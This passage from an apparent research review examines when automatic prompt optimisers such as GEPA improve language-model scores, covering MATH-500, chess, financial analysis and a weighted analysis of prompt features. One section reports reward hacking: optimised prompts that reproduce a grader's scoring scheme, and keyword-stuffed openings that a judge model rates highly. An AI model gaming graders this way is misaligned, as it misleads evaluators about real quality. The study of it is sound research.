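| DeepSeek V4 Flash, MATH-500 (250 questions) | 85.2 | 87.2 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, MATH-500 (250 questions) | 82.8 | 86.8 | 90.4 |

GEPA did not help on HotpotQA, although it had gained 20 points or more there in Agrawal and colleagues' tests. The seed prompt in those tests did not explain how to search, whereas here the prompt already contained the passages. On Qwen, GEPA just returned the one-line prompt.

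Both gains on MATH-500 are statistically significant. Giummarra and colleagues checked every answer that changed on DeepSeek. With GEPA's prompt, 18 answers went from being marked wrong to being marked right, and 4 went the other way. In 12 of the 18, the model had used all 4,096 tokens under the one-line prompt without giving an answer. In the other six, the original answer was mathematically right but in a form the scoring program rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. They found no case where the new prompt corrected faulty reasoning.

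Most of DeepSeek's gain therefore came from answers that had previously hit the output limit, a failure that Yang and Li classify as one a prompt cannot fix. GEPA's prompt told the model to give only the boxed answer, and the average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727.

On Qwen, the new prompt corrected 22 wrong answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. Only one request timed out under each prompt, so timeouts don't explain the gain. Some of the corrected answers may still have run into the token limit, as happened on DeepSeek.

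Prompt optimisation can fail to help a reasoning model even when the model's score is low. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tried six optimisers on eight models, with 559 test puzzles. GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark reasoned at length before each move, and each solved about 32% of the puzzles. No optimiser significantly improved either model, and in one case adding exemplars lowered Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2%.

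Four of the other six models improved significantly, by up to 7.6 points. GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not, even though their replies were only about 12 tokens long. A search may therefore fail even without lengthy reasoning.

*Revisiting Prompt Optimization with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that prompt optimisation substantially improved the performance of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1, on event extraction, the task of finding the events described in a text and labelling their details. This is probably because a prompt can include a dataset's labelling conventions, which a model cannot work out by reasoning about the text alone.

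### GEPA's gain on gpt-6

Missing information about the task may also explain GEPA's success on gpt-6. These are the scores for financial analysis.

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 70.4 |
| ESPO, which adopted no new prompt | 70.2 |
| GEPA's prompt, first test | 89.1 |
| GEPA's prompt, second test | 84.4 |
| GEPA's prompt without its style rules | 80.9 |

The first test suggests a gain of almost 19 points. Yang and Li report a gain of 14 points, which matches the second test of the same prompt.

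The style rules section of GEPA's prompt reproduced part of the scoring scheme. The rules required a summary in one of two set forms, listed the figures to include and came with a warning that violations would fail. GEPA derived them from feedback that scored each part of an answer separately.

Removing this section lowered the score by 3.5 points. Yang and Li credit the remaining 10.5 points to better instructions, such as the order of the calculations and the meaning of accounting terms. This split is very rough, because the two tests of the unchanged prompt differed by 4.7 points, more than the apparent effect of the style rules. The overall gain is better supported, since even the shortened prompt beat zero-shot by more than 10 points. However, it comes from one search and a small test.

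Whether the style rules count as cheating depends on what the user wants. If the user needs the summary in a set form, the original prompt should have specified it. If only the scoring program requires that form, the rules raise the score without improving the analysis.

Such rules are at least easy to find in a prompt. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, found that GEPA's prompts described scoring loopholes in plain language, and that removing those passages reduced the unwanted behaviour while keeping legitimate gains. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a less explicit case, in which an optimiser made the model open every explanation with stock phrases full of keywords that the scoring model rated highly.

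The gain on gpt-6 does not clearly belong to any of the three kinds of headroom. The zero-shot replies seem to have earned nearly full marks for format already, and the improvement was in accuracy, from 41% to about 69%. The new prompt supplied task details that the original had left out. Yang and Li's third category covers this only if "protocol" includes what the user wants calculated as well as how the answer should look.

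It is also unclear why GEPA gained 14 points or more on gpt-6 but almost nothing on qwen3.8-flash on the same task. Yang and Li reached gpt-6 through a gateway that sometimes substituted another model without notice, which may complicate the comparison, although they excluded results when they could not verify which model had answered.

ESPO's stricter selection avoided the style rules but also missed the gain. In 77 further comparisons, Yang and Li tested a cautious rule that sometimes reverted to the zero-shot prompt. It won 37 times, while taking the prompt with the best validation score won 47 times. Most of the cautious rule's losses came from reverting unnecessarily, often in creative writing. Optimised prompts could therefore beat the zero-shot prompt on tasks that have no single correct answer.

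### Comparing one revision at a time

Gong and Wen compared each prompt with the next revision in the same search, whereas the coin-flip study compared the results of whole searches. They collected 19,803 such pairs from MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA, using 11 datasets and five models, including GPT-5.2 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their main analysis uses only the 2,095 pairs from MIPROv2.

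GPT-4o rated every prompt from 1 to 10 on 12 features, including metacognition (instructions to reason or to monitor one's own reasoning) and extraneous load (redundant or irrelevant material). For each feature, Gong and Wen compared the change in accuracy after revisions that raised the rating with the change after revisions that did not.

A simple comparison could mislead because optimisers don't choose edits at random. If an optimiser adds advice mainly to prompts that are doing badly, those prompts may improve for other reasons, which would make the advice look useful.

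Gong and Wen therefore estimated the probability e that each revision would raise the feature, given facts about the earlier prompt such as its length, headroom, dataset and model. If a share s of all revisions raised the feature, each revision gets the weight

$$w = \begin{cases} s/e & \text{if it raised the feature} \\ (1-s)/(1-e) & \text{if it did not} \end{cases}$$

Suppose half of all revisions add self-monitoring advice, but 80% of revisions to a certain kind of prompt do. A revision of such a prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6, if it adds the advice, and 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, if it does not. Giving the less common choice more weight makes the starting prompts more alike between revisions with the advice and those without it. The estimated effect is the difference between the weighted averages of these two groups.

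This method can adjust only for what the researchers measured, which did not include the earlier history of a search. Optimisers also often change several things at once, so an effect attributed to one edit may come from another. An experiment that added a single sentence to randomly chosen prompts would be more convincing.

### Two results out of sixty

Gong and Wen tested 12 features in each of five groups of tasks, for a total of 60 tests. Eleven were significant at the 5% level, compared with about three expected by chance alone. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the value in position i with 0.05 × i/60. Two results survived, so both had p-values of about 0.0017 or less.

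The table gives the estimated effects of four features on accuracy, in percentage points. Only the sequential results for metacognition and extraneous load remained significant after the correction.

| Feature that increased | Commonsense | Mathematics | Logic | Multi-hop | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | −1.9 | −2.9 | +1.9 | −1.9 | +6.2 |
| Extraneous load | +3.2 | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.7 | −6.0 |
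| Exemplars | 0.0 | +1.7 | −1.7 | +3.3 | −4.4 |
| Clarity | −0.6 | −6.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.4 |

Both surviving results come from one dataset, Last Letters, so they are weak evidence about sequential tasks in general. The metacognition rating covers instructions to reason, so its 6-point gain may partly reflect the benefit the trigger had already shown on this dataset.

Simple word counts support the result for metacognition. On Last Letters, revisions that used more words about reasoning or steps were associated with gains of 6 to 8 points, although these figures did not receive the same correction. Longer prompts were also associated with a gain of almost 10 points, so length itself does not explain the loss from extraneous load. The extraneous load result depends on GPT-4o's judgement of which material was irrelevant.

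In mathematics, nine of the 12 features had negative estimates, but none was statistically significant after the correction. The average starting accuracy was 97%, so a revision could raise it by at most about 3 points but could lower it by many more. Gong and Wen concluded that ceiling effects were minor because they found only a weak link between headroom and gains across all the tasks. That does not rule out a strong effect in mathematics, where scores were closest to the ceiling.

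In a separate set of 15 tests on phrases that the optimisers had inserted, two results remained significant after correction. Phrases such as "make sure to" were associated with a loss of 10.3 points in mathematics. Most of this came from MultiArith, where the unadjusted loss was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on GSM8K. The large loss on easy arithmetic may reflect a problem with answer format, or the optimisers may have added these phrases to prompts that were already failing.

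Asking for a short or simple answer was associated with a drop of 8.3 points in logic. The drop appeared on both logic datasets, Boolean expressions and Coin Flip. A plausible reason is that a model asked for brevity skips the written steps these tasks need.

Gong and Wen also ran a small experiment to check that asking for steps does not harm performance on mathematics in general. On 25 GSM8K problems, a prompt that asked for steps and a marked final answer raised the score of Qwen2-VL 7B, a small older model, from 28% to 60%. Asking for a marked answer may account for some of the gain.

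The associations do not yet reliably predict when optimisation will work. Gong and Wen combined them into a score meant to predict which types of task an optimiser would improve, but its predictions were worse than chance on types of task left out of the calculation.
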